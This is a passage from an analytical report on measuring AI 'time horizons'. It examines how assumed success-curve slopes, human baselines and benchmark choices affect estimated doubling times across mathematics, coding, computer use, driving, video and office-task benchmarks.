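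Mock AIME shows how much these choices matter. METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, which implies about 5 minutes for the first question and 24 for the last. It then adjusted for human failure by estimating the total time people would spend if they tried a question one after another until someone solved it. For a strong contestant who gets about 10 of the 15 questions right, METR put the chance of success at 98% on the first question and 10% on the last. The adjusted lengths therefore run from about 5 minutes to about 4 hours.

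The adjustment increases the range of task lengths the exam covers from 2.3 doublings to 5.6, but the AI systems' answers stay the same. If the adjustment stretched the scale evenly, it would make the success curve about 2.4 times shallower and the horizon grow about 2.4 times as fast. METR's doubling time for Mock AIME is about 3 months, and without the adjustment it would be roughly 7 months.

The adjustment is reasonable because a question that most contestants fail is harder than its solving time suggests. But METR did not adjust its software tasks, where many people failed for reasons that don't apply to AI systems. METR says this may make the software horizons too short compared with the others. The difference in method could also affect the comparison of growth rates, since the adjustment increases the estimated length of hard tasks more than that of easy ones.

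Missing scores can also affect the trend. The earliest system in the LiveCodeBench data is Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. METR thinks the larger Claude 3 Opus, which is missing from the data, would plausibly have done much better. Leaving out a strong early system makes the estimated starting point too low and the estimated growth too fast.

### Steeper curves in programming contests

METR could fit slopes wherever it had results by question or difficulty level. The slope on LiveCodeBench was much steeper than on the software suite. METR calculates that the two would be equal if hard LiveCodeBench problems took about 40 times as long as easy ones, but Kwa's times differ by a factor of five. Five times as long is 2.3 doublings and 40 times is 5.3, so the same drop in success occurs over fewer doublings, which implies a slope of about 1.4 per doubling on LiveCodeBench.

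METR suspects that hard contest problems are harder for reasons mostly unrelated to length. For example, a problem may need an unusual idea but take only a little longer once someone has it. That would mean a high difficulty per doubling, v, although higher discrimination or less variation among problems of equal length could also explain the slope.

On LiveCodeBench and Mock AIME, as on the software suite, weak and strong systems had similar slopes.

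On GPQA Diamond, by contrast, the time humans needed for a question predicted success well for GPT-4 Turbo but poorly for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger system. The best systems did almost as well on long questions as on short ones, so METR could not measure their horizons reliably and excluded from the trend the points where human time predicted success least well.

Errors in the answer key are one possible cause, and METR proposed a further analysis to check this. Suppose 5% of the official answers are wrong, regardless of question length. A system that gets every other question right will score 95% at every length, so its success curve is flat and never falls to 50%. METR's model has a floor, the chance accuracy c, but no ceiling below 100%, so these failures can only appear in the fit as a weak effect of length. GPQA Diamond also has few questions and a narrow range of lengths, which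 makes its slopes noisy.

### What a wrong slope does to the doubling time

Take a benchmark on which every task takes people one hour. Over a year, the best score rises from 50% to 90%. The log-odds of success rise from 0 to 2.2, and dividing by the slope gives the number of doublings:

- With β = 0.6, the horizon doubles 3.7 times, from 1 hour to 12.7 hours. The doubling time is 3.3 months.
- With β = 1.2, it doubles 1.8 times, from 1 hour to 3.6 hours. The doubling time is 6.6 months.

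The scores are identical, and only the assumed slope differs. For a benchmark of equal-length tasks, the general rule is

estimated doublings = true doublings × (true β / assumed β)

It makes no difference whether the true slope is steep because of a high a or a high v. Scores measure only the change in log-odds, and converting that change into task length always requires the slope.

If the assumed slope is too shallow, a system that scores 10% gets a horizon that is too short, and one that scores 90% gets a horizon that is too long. Both errors make the trend steeper.

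The steepness of the curve matters less when a benchmark's tasks vary widely in length. If they range from one minute to many hours, the overall score mostly reflects how many tasks are shorter than the system's horizon. The following table repeats the calculation for a rise from 50% to 90% in a year, with tasks spread evenly on a logarithmic scale of length.

| Longest task compared with shortest | Doublings at β = 0.6 | Doublings at β = 1.2 | Doubling time at β = 0.6 | Doubling time at β = 1.2 |
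|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same length | 3.7 | 1.8 | 3.3 months | 6.6 months |
| 16 times as long | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 months | 5.0 months |
| About 1,000 times as long | 5.3 | 4.3 | 2.3 months | 2.8 months |

Assuming a slope of 0.6 when it is 1.2 doubles the growth rate in the first row but raises it by only about a quarter in the last. METR's software suite is like the last row. LiveCodeBench is closer to the middle row, since METR's assumed times for it run from 4 to 80 minutes.

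METR found this distortion in its own check, when it re-estimated LiveCodeBench horizons as if it had only overall scores, with β fixed at 0.6. The resulting trend was steeper than the one from the fitted slopes. OpenAI's o4-mini had a much longer horizon than earlier systems under the overall-score method, but only a somewhat longer one on the fitted curves.

Even this check depends on Kwa's times. If hard LiveCodeBench problems take 40 times as long as easy ones, 0.6 is about the right slope and the faster trend is more accurate. METR considers a factor of 40 unlikely, but no one timed people on these problems under controlled conditions for the study.

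The same check is harder to interpret for GPQA. METR reports that the overall-score method again gave a steeper trend, and attributes this to the low slopes of the best systems. By the algebra above, assuming 0.6 when the true slope is lower should instead make the horizons of high scorers too short and growth too slow. METR may have misworded this, since it then calls LiveCodeBench "the opposite" case. The two GPQA trends also use scores from different sources, which could explain the difference.

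METR apparently had to rely on the assumed slope for MATH, since it lists results for individual MATH problems among the data it still wants. If MATH has a slope like LiveCodeBench's, its true doubling time is longer than METR's estimate. METR recommends the overall-score method only where more detailed data don't exist, and asks researchers to publish results for each task.

### Project Euler

A mathematics benchmark with results for every problem became available in 2026. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) analysed 3,840 attempts by AI systems at 50 problems from Project Euler, a website of maths puzzles that usually require some programming. Each problem has a single numerical answer. The attempts come from MathArena, a project that tests AI systems on recent competition problems and lets them run code.

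Holmes and Schmitt took the human times from the website's public records, which show how long after a problem's publication each person first submitted the right answer. Someone who starts a day late therefore seems to have taken a day longer. To limit this effect, they used the geometric mean of the five fastest solvers' times. The results therefore reflect very fast experts rather than the typical professionals represented in METR's software times.

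With this baseline, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the longest 50% horizon, at 4.3 hours, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 3.4 hours and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2.6. The slopes, calculated from the ratio of each system's 50% horizon to its 80% horizon, are 0.83 per doubling for GPT-5.4, 0.98 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1.41 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 17 systems that worked without an added problem-solving program have slopes steeper than 0.6, ranging from about 0.8 to 2.0 with a median of 1.3.

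Zhao's fits to METR's software tasks include three of the same systems, although the settings may not match exactly.

| System | Project Euler 50% horizon | Software 50% horizon | Project Euler slope | Software slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 34 min | 241 min | 1.08 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36 min | 218 min | 1.20 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 203 min | 664 min | 0.98 | 0.42 |

The slope on Project Euler is roughly double the slope on software for all three systems. If only overall scores had been available for Project Euler, a researcher who assumed a slope of 0.6 could have overestimated the growth rate by a factor of up to about two.

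In the table, the time horizon doubles 1.5 times on software and 2.6 times on Project Euler from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, so one conversion constant cannot fit both. This evidence is weak because the 90% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 on Project Euler runs from 1.8 to 9.3 hours, and the lower end would give only 1.7 doublings.

Holmes and Schmitt estimate that the best Project Euler horizon doubled about every 75 days between March 2025 and March 2026. Only seven systems determine this trend. The first, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved just 15% of its attempts, so its horizon of about 5 minutes is uncertain. The 50% horizons of the three best systems are also uncertain, because only three or four of the 50 problems are longer. Their 80% horizons, all between 1 and 1.4 hours, are more reliable because more problems are close to that length.

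The choice of human baseline matters even more. GPT-5.4's horizon is 2.7 hours when the baseline is the single fastest solver and 107 hours when it is the 50 fastest. The horizon rises by a factor of 40, while the average human time rises by a factor of only 12.5. Including slower solvers therefore increases human times by a larger factor on long problems than on short ones, which changes v as well as the offset u. As a result, GPT-5.4's slope falls from 0.83 to 0.53 and the same progress covers more doublings, so the 75-day figure also depends on using the five fastest solvers. The baseline can even change the ranking of systems, since Claude Opus 4.6 is ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with the five fastest solvers but behind it with the 20 fastest.

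Holmes and Schmitt also fitted a constant-risk curve like the one Ord saw in METR's early data. Its only free parameter is the half-life, and it fits most systems fairly well. GPT-5.4 has a half-life of 4.1 hours, close to its horizon of 4.3 hours. The next two systems are Gemini 3.1 Pro at 3.2 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 at 3.0, the reverse of their order by horizon. Fixing the curve's shape in advance is another way of assuming a slope, and here it is enough to change how these two systems rank.

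Some of the systems ran inside an agent program that breaks problems into parts and retries after mistakes. With one such program, GPT-5's horizon rose from 0.56 to 1.44 hours, a gain of 1.4 doublings with no change to the underlying model. A single index score for GPT-5 could not predict that gain. But the comparison wasn't controlled, because the two versions made different numbers of attempts and the agent programs could get feedback on whether a submitted answer was right.

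Human time may also measure difficulty unevenly on this benchmark. Holmes and Schmitt point out that a solver first has to find a mathematical shortcut and then write code to compute the answer. AI systems write code quickly, so two problems that take people equally long could differ greatly in difficulty for an AI system if one is mostly insight and the other mostly programming. Holmes and Schmitt call their horizons "benchmark-specific" summaries that depend on the human baseline, the kind of task and the mix of attempts, and warn against treating the horizons as universal constants of the AI systems.

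As a safeguard, Nguyen and Fithian suggest reading any new benchmark's time horizons alongside a plot of each task's estimated difficulty against its human time. For Project Euler, such a plot could show whether difficulty rises in a straight line or has a flat stretch like the one in METR's software suite.

### Harder mathematics

Contest problems take people hours at most, while research problems can take years. Extending the success curve that far requires data on how long people take to solve much harder problems, which is difficult to get.

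FrontierMath is a set of 338 problems written and checked by expert mathematicians. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the typical problem at multiple hours of work for a specialist and the hardest at multiple days. These ranges show that the problems are long, but estimating a slope requires a time for each problem. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems. Any errors that affected the answers would have limited scores before then, as a faulty answer key would on GPQA Diamond.

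Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a contest in which about 40 strong undergraduates and subject experts, working in eight teams, had 4.5 hours to answer 23 FrontierMath questions. OpenAI's o4-mini beat the average team but solved fewer problems than the teams did between them. This result compares an AI system with people at one point in time, and a team's score under a shared time limit does not show how long any single problem takes.

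First Proof comes closer to real research. Mathematicians contribute statements they have proved but not yet published, AI systems get one attempt at each, and human referees grade their proofs. Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, calls it probably the most comprehensive picture of AI's abilities in research mathematics, but says it has not run long enough for meaningful extrapolation. Its second batch had ten problems, and one attempt at each would give only a very loose estimate of a success curve, even if we knew how long every proof took a human.

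Williamson argues that human time is a critical measure of difficulty in mathematics, where a researcher may work on one problem for decades. To show that AI systems are managing longer tasks, he uses METR's chart, which is based on software tasks. The chart supports his general expectation that AI systems will keep improving, but using it to predict how long a proof they could manage in a given year would assume that mathematics has the same v and u as software. The Project Euler results give reason to doubt that assumption.

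Where human times are missing, researchers could have an AI system estimate them. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) tested this approach on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest website. The estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers, so they account for about 42% of the variation in those times. Random errors in the estimates would make success curves too shallow, but if the estimates partly reflect what AI systems find hard, the curves could be too steep.

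Measured times may also increasingly reflect AI help, because more people are using AI in mathematics. Holmes and Schmitt note that some of the fastest Project Euler solvers may have used AI, especially on recent problems. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April. A horizon based on AI-assisted times would no longer compare AI systems with unaided people.

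## Computer use, web tasks and driving: separating a gap in level from a gap in rate

Computer use and driving were the outliers in METR's 2025 comparison of domains. Time horizons for operating a desktop or a website were far shorter than those for software and mathematics but grew about as fast, which is a gap in level. Driving improved several times more slowly than the other domains, which is a gap in rate. The two gaps affect conversion between capability scales differently.

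### Fifty times shorter, or two years behind

METR used two benchmarks for computer use. OSWorld tests AI systems on small jobs on a Linux desktop, such as duplicating two slides or filling in blank spreadsheet cells. WebArena tests them on tasks in working copies of everyday websites. METR estimated that horizons on these benchmarks were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and reasoning, and about 50 times shorter as of March 2025. Software horizons were then around 100 minutes, so computer-use horizons were around 2 minutes.

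A factor of 50 is log₂ 50 ≈ 5.64 doublings. At four months per doubling, a 50-fold gain in software took 5.64 × 4 ≈ 23 months, so METR described computer use as about two years behind. Factors of 40 and 100 give lags of 21 and 27 months.

The lag stays at two years only if both domains keep doubling at the same rate. Suppose software doubles every four months and the gap starts at a factor of 50:

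| Doubling time for computer use | Gap after two years | Lag after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 13 times | 15 months |
| 4 months | 50 times | 23 months |
| 5 months | 115 times | 27 months |

Describing the gap as a factor also differs from describing it as a lag when the pace of progress changes. Software's doubling time has fallen from about seven months to about four. If computer use sped up by the same amount on the same date, the gap would still be a factor of 50, but the lag would shrink from 39 months to 23. If computer use repeated software's history two years late, the lag would stay at two years, but the factor would grow because software would speed up first.

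### Better evidence for the level than for the rate

METR had only overall scores for OSWorld and WebArena, so it again assumed a slope of 0.6. Results for individual tasks on both benchmarks are among the data METR most wants.

The assumed slope has little effect on the level, because the best scores in 2025 were close to 50%. Epoch AI reported that year that the best system completed 42.5% of OSWorld tasks, while humans completed about 73% and took a median of 112 seconds. METR divided all OSWorld times by the human success rate of 72.36%, which raises the median to 155 seconds. If every task took that long, a score of 42.5% would mean a horizon of 109 seconds with a slope of 0.6, or 130 seconds with a slope of 1.2. Both are roughly one-fiftieth of the 100-minute horizon for software.

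The growth rate is much less certain. A later review by Epoch AI reports that the best OSWorld scores rose from less than 10% to almost 70%. Going from 10% to 70% adds 3.0 log-odds, which is 5.1 doublings with a slope of 0.6 log-odds per doubling but 2.5 with a slope of 1.2. METR's finding that computer use grew at a similar rate therefore depends heavily on a slope that METR could not check.

The human times are also rough. METR took them from the lengths of demonstrations for OSWorld and from recorded traces of people doing the tasks for WebArena. METR timed professionals on software tasks, but OSWorld's human testers were college students, and Epoch AI expects that many of the longest times include learning an unfamiliar program, such as the image editor GIMP.

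Dividing every OSWorld time by the same human success rate lengthens the horizon by a factor of 1.38, or about two months of progress, without affecting the growth rate. But people probably failed more often on the longer tasks. If so, correcting each task separately, as METR did for its mathematics exam, would increase the longer times by a larger factor and make growth look faster.

OSWorld's developers rewrote most of its instructions and scoring functions in July 2025 and have since revised another 10% of the instructions. Repairing an impossible task raises scores even if AI systems have not improved. Epoch AI found that about 15% of the tasks need only a command line, and that for another 30% a system can replace much of the clicking with code. Some of the apparent progress in computer use may therefore be progress in programming.

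### Do inaccurate clicks explain the gap?

One explanation METR considered is poor tooling. The OSWorld paper had examined 550 failures and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. The AI system often planned the right steps and then clicked in the wrong place. Such errors add up over a task. Epoch AI puts the median task at six actions, based on counts of the fewest actions each task needs. If actions fail independently, a failure rate of one in nine per action lowers the success rate on a six-action task to about 50%.

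Even so, bad clicks probably can't explain a 50-fold gap between computer use and software. If failures arrive at a constant rate and bad clicks cause three-quarters of them, perfect clicking would cut the failure rate to a quarter and make the horizon four times as long. The horizon for software would still be about 12 times as long as the one for computer use. Perfect clicking could help less than this, because a failed attempt that contains a bad click may also contain other mistakes.

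WebArena is further evidence against the explanation. Agents there can read the page's underlying structure as text and select a button by name, without locating it on a screenshot. Their horizons were still about 50 times shorter than in other domains.

Later studies found problems with long sequences of actions and, in some settings, with precise control. In *DocOS* (2026), most systems with access to documentation passed nearly all one-step tasks but almost none that needed more than four steps. If errors were independent, a system that gets 95% of single steps right should complete 77% of five-step tasks, so independent errors cannot explain such a sharp fall. *DocOS* measures length in steps, so its results do not give a slope in human time. *OSExpert* (2026) reports success rates of 0 to 10% on unfamiliar interfaces and fine-grained actions, even for systems that do well on OSWorld.

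### From OSWorld-Verified to OSWorld 2.0

On OSWorld-Verified, the corrected version of OSWorld, OpenAI reported in 2026 that GPT-5.4 scored 75.0%, compared with 47.3% for GPT-5.2 and 72.4% for humans. OpenAI called this state of the art, although Epoch AI had expected scores above 85% by the end of 2025. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% and the best agent of any type 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*.

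These scores are too high to give a useful horizon. With a median task of 155 seconds, a score of 86% implies a horizon of 21 minutes if the slope is 0.6 and 7 minutes if it is 1.2. Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of OSWorld tasks. If those errors made a tenth of the tasks impossible to pass, the same score would imply a horizon of about 90 minutes at a slope of 0.6.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 completed 67.3% of the web tasks in WebArena-Verified. Its horizon is therefore longer than a typical task in that benchmark, but we can't tell how much longer from an overall score.

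OSWorld 2.0 has much longer tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) describes 108 workflows with a median human time of about 1.6 hours, 48 times the median for the original benchmark. One task is to file an expense claim using receipts, bank records and an earlier report, while new emails arrive. Two annotators gave a time range for each task, and XLANG Lab combined the midpoints. It then reported the share of tasks that systems completed in full:

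| Estimated human time | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 min | 25 | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| 45–90 min | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| 90–137 min | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 137–163 min | 21 | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| 163–360 min | 17 | 0% | 0% |

Neither system reaches 50% in any group, so their 50% horizons are shorter than most of the tasks. A rough logistic fit to GPT-5.5's results gives a slope of about 0.6 and a horizon of about 8 minutes. That fit rests on only 15 completed tasks, and slopes from about 0.1 to 1.1 are also plausible.

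METR mentions that a slope can also be estimated by comparing two benchmarks from the same domain. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of OSWorld-Verified and 20.6% of OSWorld 2.0, a drop of 3.0 log-odds over 5.6 doublings in median task length. This gives a slope of 0.53, close to METR's assumption. But METR warns that such benchmarks differ in more than length. XLANG Lab deliberately chose complications for OSWorld 2.0 that earlier benchmarks lacked, such as hidden information and conflicting instructions, so part of the drop is not due to task length.

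XLANG Lab doubts that horizon trends from software carry over fully to computer use. It sorted tasks by how long they take people and by the average partial credit AI systems earned. Of the tasks that take people less than 30 minutes, 11% were easy for AI systems and 44% were hard. For example, a person can easily close a moving pop-up, but an AI system working from screenshots may click where the pop-up used to be.

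These results are weaker evidence against time horizons than XLANG Lab suggests. The share of tasks that were hard for AI systems rose with the time people needed, from 44% to 57% to 76%. If horizons in a domain are only a few minutes long, we would expect many 20-minute tasks to be hard. The pop-up example shows that difficulty varies among tasks of equal length, and *OS-Omni* (2026) describes the opposite case, where people can be slow at repetitive data entry that an AI system does efficiently. This variation need not affect how fast time horizons grow.

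### Full completion and partial credit

OSWorld 2.0 has two scores, and confusing them would make the gap with software appear to close. The binary score counts only tasks that pass every check, while the partial score gives credit for each check passed, out of about 27 per task. Only the binary score corresponds to the probability of success in METR's curve, and Epoch AI's chart also uses the binary score.

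GPT-5.6 Sol has a binary score of 27.3% and a partial score of 62.7% on the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*. Treating the partial score as a completion rate would add 2.5 doublings to the horizon at a slope of 0.6, making it more than five times too long. The 72.6% that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra is also a partial score.

Test settings also affect scores. Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% full completion, but notes that the run used modified tasks and grading and is not directly comparable with official results. Step limits can have a large effect. Snorkel AI reports that Claude Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of tasks with 500 steps and 4.6% with 150, a difference equivalent to about two doublings, but GPT-5.5 scored 13% under both limits.

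### Has the computer-use gap changed?

By November 2026, Claude Opus 5 led Snorkel AI's leaderboard with 44.3% full completion. A second entry for the same model, with the same effort setting and tool type, lists 31.4%. Snorkel AI does not explain the difference, but the benchmark has had several releases.

METR's method for overall scores, used with the five groups of task lengths and a slope of 0.6, gives rough horizons of about 15 minutes for Claude Opus 4.8 and 31 to 64 minutes for Opus 5. For software tasks, METR has no reliable figures above 16 hours, so the later horizons below start from its figure of 8 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and assume a doubling every four months.

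| Date | Software horizon | Computer-use horizon | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | about 100 min | about 2 min | about 50 times |
| June 2026 | 17–24 h (extrapolated) | about 15 min (Opus 4.8) | 65–95 times |
| July 2026 | 20–28 h (extrapolated) | 31–64 min (Opus 5) | 20–55 times |

The gap has probably stayed roughly constant, though it may have narrowed with Opus 5. By July 2026, it would have reached about 125 times if the computer-use horizon had doubled every six months since March 2025, or fallen to about 20 times if the horizon had doubled every three months. The estimates are too rough to narrow down the growth rate much further. They also depend on the assumed slope. With a slope of 1.2 instead of 0.6, Opus 4.8's horizon would be 29 minutes and June's gap would be 35 to 50 times.

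Computer-use horizons grew from about 2 minutes to at least half an hour in 16 months, but the gap between them and software horizons hardly changed.

### Driving

For driving, METR used data on Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which drives the car while a person supervises. METR counts an hour of driving without a disengagement, in which the person takes over, as success on a one-hour task. It estimated that the horizon grew by about 0.6 doublings a year, a doubling time of 20 months.

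The data are average distances between disengagements. METR weighted city and highway miles equally and assumed speeds of 30 and 60 miles per hour, so one mile takes 1.5 minutes on average. A version that averages 40 miles between disengagements therefore averages 60 minutes between them.

To get from this mean to a 50% horizon, METR assumed a constant failure rate. If the mean time between disengagements is k, then

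probability of no disengagement for time t = e^(−t/k)

which equals 50% when t = k·ln 2, or about 0.69k. A mean of 60 minutes therefore gives a horizon of 42 minutes. The same formula gives an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. The assumption thus fixes the shape of the success curve, so METR did not need to fit a slope.

Failure rates vary between roads. Suppose drivers spend half their time on easy roads, with one disengagement every 10 hours, and half on hard roads, with one every hour. The mean time between disengagements is 1.8 hours, and multiplying by ln 2 gives a horizon of 1.3 hours. But if each trip is entirely on one type of road, half of all 1.8-hour trips would finish without a disengagement, so the actual horizon is 1.8 hours and the formula's is about 30% too short. The formula still gives the right growth rate if the mix of roads stays the same and failure rates fall by the same proportion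 on both types.

The mix of driving conditions may not stay the same, because the data come from surveys and two tracking apps. METR notes that people may turn the system on only in conditions they expect it to handle. This would make horizons look too long at any given time. The data will understate the software's rate of progress if drivers also use it on harder roads as it improves, and overstate that rate if they instead learn to avoid situations where it fails.

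METR thinks a bigger problem is that Tesla is probably far behind Waymo, which does not publish the data METR would need. Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, but METR could not tell what the claim meant. If an intervention meant the same as a disengagement, even 1,000 miles would give a horizon of about 17 hours under METR's assumptions. The 20-month doubling time therefore describes only Tesla's product up to mid-2025, and the best driving systems may have improved at a different pace.

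### One extra number or two

If computer use stays 50 times behind software, a forecaster can convert between their horizons with one extra number:

log₂ h(computer use) = log₂ h(software) − 5.6

With horizons doubling every four months in both domains, an index that rises 15 points a year gains five points per doubling in each. If one ability drives both domains, they differ in the offset u but not in v.

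Driving needs a second number for the rate. Software's three doublings a year and driving's 0.6 differ by 2.4 doublings, so the ratio between their horizons changes by a factor of 5.3 every year. A multiplier that was exactly right in January would be off by a factor of two by June. The conversion has to be

log₂ h(driving) = c + 0.2·log₂ h(software)

where c sets the starting level and 0.2 is the ratio of the two growth rates. The same index would rise 25 points for every doubling in driving.

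That 25 is not a measurement of v, because an index built from language-model benchmarks does not track the ability of Tesla's driving software.

Researchers could test the conversion directly for computer use, because the same general-purpose models attempt both desktop and software tasks. They would need horizons in both domains for several systems of different ability. XLANG Lab has published results by task length for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but METR's tracker lists both as recent models without a software horizon.

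## Tasks whose length barely predicts success: video questions, freelance coding and office work

On software tasks and contest problems, AI systems clearly succeed less often when tasks take people longer. In some other kinds of work, the drop is barely detectable, so the success curve is almost flat and the estimated 50% horizon can be anywhere from seconds to years. Researchers can't trust any conversion constant for such tasks until they know why the curve is flat, because several possible causes would hide a normal relation between length and difficulty.

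### How a flat curve exaggerates the horizon

A one-unit gain in log-odds lengthens the horizon by 1/β doublings. The table shows the effect for two systems that score 60% and 40% on one-hour tasks.

| Slope β | Doublings per unit of log-odds | As a factor | Horizon at a score of 60% | Horizon at a score of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 96 min | 38 min |
| 0.25 | 4 | 16 | 3.1 h | 19 min |
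| 0.1 | 10 | about 1,000 | 17 h | 3.6 min |
| 0.05 | 20 | about 1 million | 11 days | 13 s |

As the slope approaches zero, the horizon grows without limit for every system that scores above 50% and shrinks toward zero for every system that scores below 50%. The horizon then shows only whether a system is above or below 50%, which we already know from its score.

Sampling error in the horizon also grows as the slope falls. A score of 60% on 400 tasks has a 95% margin of about 5 percentage points, or 0.2 log-odds. This changes the horizon by a factor of 1.3 in either direction at a slope of 0.6, and by a factor of 4 at a slope of 0.1. A low slope also puts the horizons for different success rates far apart. At a slope of 0.1, a system with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of about 10 seconds.

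### Video questions

METR's 2025 comparison of domains included Video-MME, a benchmark of questions about videos of different lengths. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than 2 minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR extrapolated that the model's success rate would fall below 50% only on videos longer than 1,000 minutes.

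If we take 1 minute and 42 minutes as typical lengths for the two groups, these scores imply a slope of about 0.14 per doubling and a horizon of about 24 hours. If each question has four possible answers, allowing for guesses cuts the horizon to a little over 2 hours.

Video length also barely affects success on LVBench. On LongVideoBench, whose videos last from 8 seconds to an hour, GPT-4o's score drops by only 10% from the shortest group to the longest. Systems usually do worse on its 8 to 15 second clips than on those of 15 to 60 seconds.

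A person may need only two minutes to answer a question about an hour-long film, because they can skip to the relevant scene. Video length is therefore a poor measure of human working time, and we can't infer from the flat curves whether working time predicts success on video questions. METR looked for data on how long people take to answer such questions and found no readily available source.

METR tested whether irrelevant footage was hiding an effect of video length. CG-Bench, another video benchmark, marks the segments a viewer needs to answer each question, and METR calls their total length the clue length. METR ran GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on all 3,000 questions. The model scored 48.7%, and its success rate fell by 0.87 percentage points for each doubling of clue length. The 95% interval ran from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3, so the data are consistent with no relation.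 Near a score of 50%, even the steepest fall in this interval is only about 0.08 log-odds per doubling.

METR suspects that answering a question about a video takes about the same number of steps however long the video is. A viewer may have to connect two or three moments, whether in a short clip or a long film. A longer video therefore doesn't necessarily give a system more chances to make a fatal mistake, the way a longer software project usually does.

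### Price instead of time

SWE-Lancer is harder to explain because its tasks are software tasks. OpenAI built this benchmark from more than 1,400 jobs on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the clients paid over $1 million in total for jobs ranging from small bug fixes to features worth up to $32,000. In some tasks the system writes code, which is graded by tests that engineers have checked three times. In others it chooses between proposals, as a manager would. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 26.2% of the coding tasks and 44.9% of the managerial ones, which would have earned it about $403,000.

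METR reports that the success of OpenAI's o1 on freelance coding jobs was not significantly correlated with a job's price range, even though expensive jobs should take longer and therefore be harder for AI systems. This surprised METR because the benchmark seems to need much the same skills as its own software tasks. Thomas Kwa still had no explanation in January 2026, when he wrote in METR's note on the limits of time horizons that price ought to be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours.

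A job's price depends on more than the hours it takes. Clients may pay more for urgent work, a rare skill or a feature that will earn a lot of money, and they may misjudge how much work a job involves. Hourly rates also vary between freelancers. These influences flatten a success curve plotted against price. If they vary as much as working hours do, and are unrelated to difficulty, a slope of 0.6 per doubling of hours becomes 0.3 per doubling of price. They would have to vary more than twice as much as the hours to reduce the slope to 0.1. That is possible, but nobody has measured how much they vary.

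The result also covers only one system and uses broad price ranges, and a correlation may exist even if it isn't statistically significant. METR advises against calculating a "task value horizon" from such data and would instead report the percentage of tasks solved or the money earned.

### What METR's exclusion rule does to the comparison

Where METR can fit a slope (β) for each system, it excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half the systems have a β below 0.25. At that slope, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.28. If the relation is weaker than that, METR doesn't consider the time horizon meaningful, and it left Video-MME out of its main charts.

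The rule makes sense for calculating horizons, but it means METR can claim that trends are similar across domains only where length predicts success.

METR's exclusion rule also affects the range of growth rates. If systems gain 1.8 log-odds a year, the horizon doubles every 4 months at a slope of 0.6, every 1.7 months at 0.25, and about every 4 weeks at Video-MME's 0.14. The benchmarks METR excludes are therefore the most likely to produce extremely short doubling times. Excluding them may partly explain why the doubling times for METR's reasoning and software benchmarks fall between 2 and 6 months.

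METR assumes a slope of 0.6 for benchmarks that publish only overall scores, so they pass the slope check automatically. A computer-use benchmark with a true slope of 0.1 would stay in the comparison, and its horizon would appear to grow at one-sixth of its true rate.

The choice of benchmarks introduces two further selection effects. METR thinks people may build benchmarks mainly for skills that are about to improve, which would make progress look faster than it is in most work. It also notes that these benchmarks hardly test the main skills of management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

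### A survey of ordinary work

The largest body of evidence on ordinary work comes from a survey. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) took 18,786 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to select the 11,768 on which a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of each task, in about 150 words, with all the necessary information.

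The researchers collected answers from 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025, limiting each answer to 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated five answers to the same example, without being told that AI had written them. They also estimated how long the task would take a person. The median estimate was 2.75 hours, and the middle 80% ran from 30 minutes to 25 hours.

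Raters scored each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would judge it. A 7 means the answer is minimally sufficient without editing, an 8 means average quality and a 9 means superior quality. Mertens and colleagues count 7 or more as success. By July 2026 they had 60,845 ratings covering 6,648 O*NET tasks, and the success rate was 60%.

Their slope is 0.27 log-odds for a tenfold increase in task length, or only 0.08 per doubling. If the success rate is 60% at one length, it is 53% for tasks ten times as long. With METR's software slope of 0.6 per doubling, it would be 17%.

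A first release of the survey, with about 17,000 ratings, gives separate slopes for 22 groups of occupations. Only six differ significantly from zero:

| Occupations | Success rate | Slope per tenfold increase in length | Slope per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 68.9% | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| Architecture and engineering | 52.8% | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 55.2% | 0.41 | 0.12 |
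| Management | 52.7% | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Education and library work | 60.4% | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Computer and mathematical work | 55.9% | 0.25 | 0.08 |

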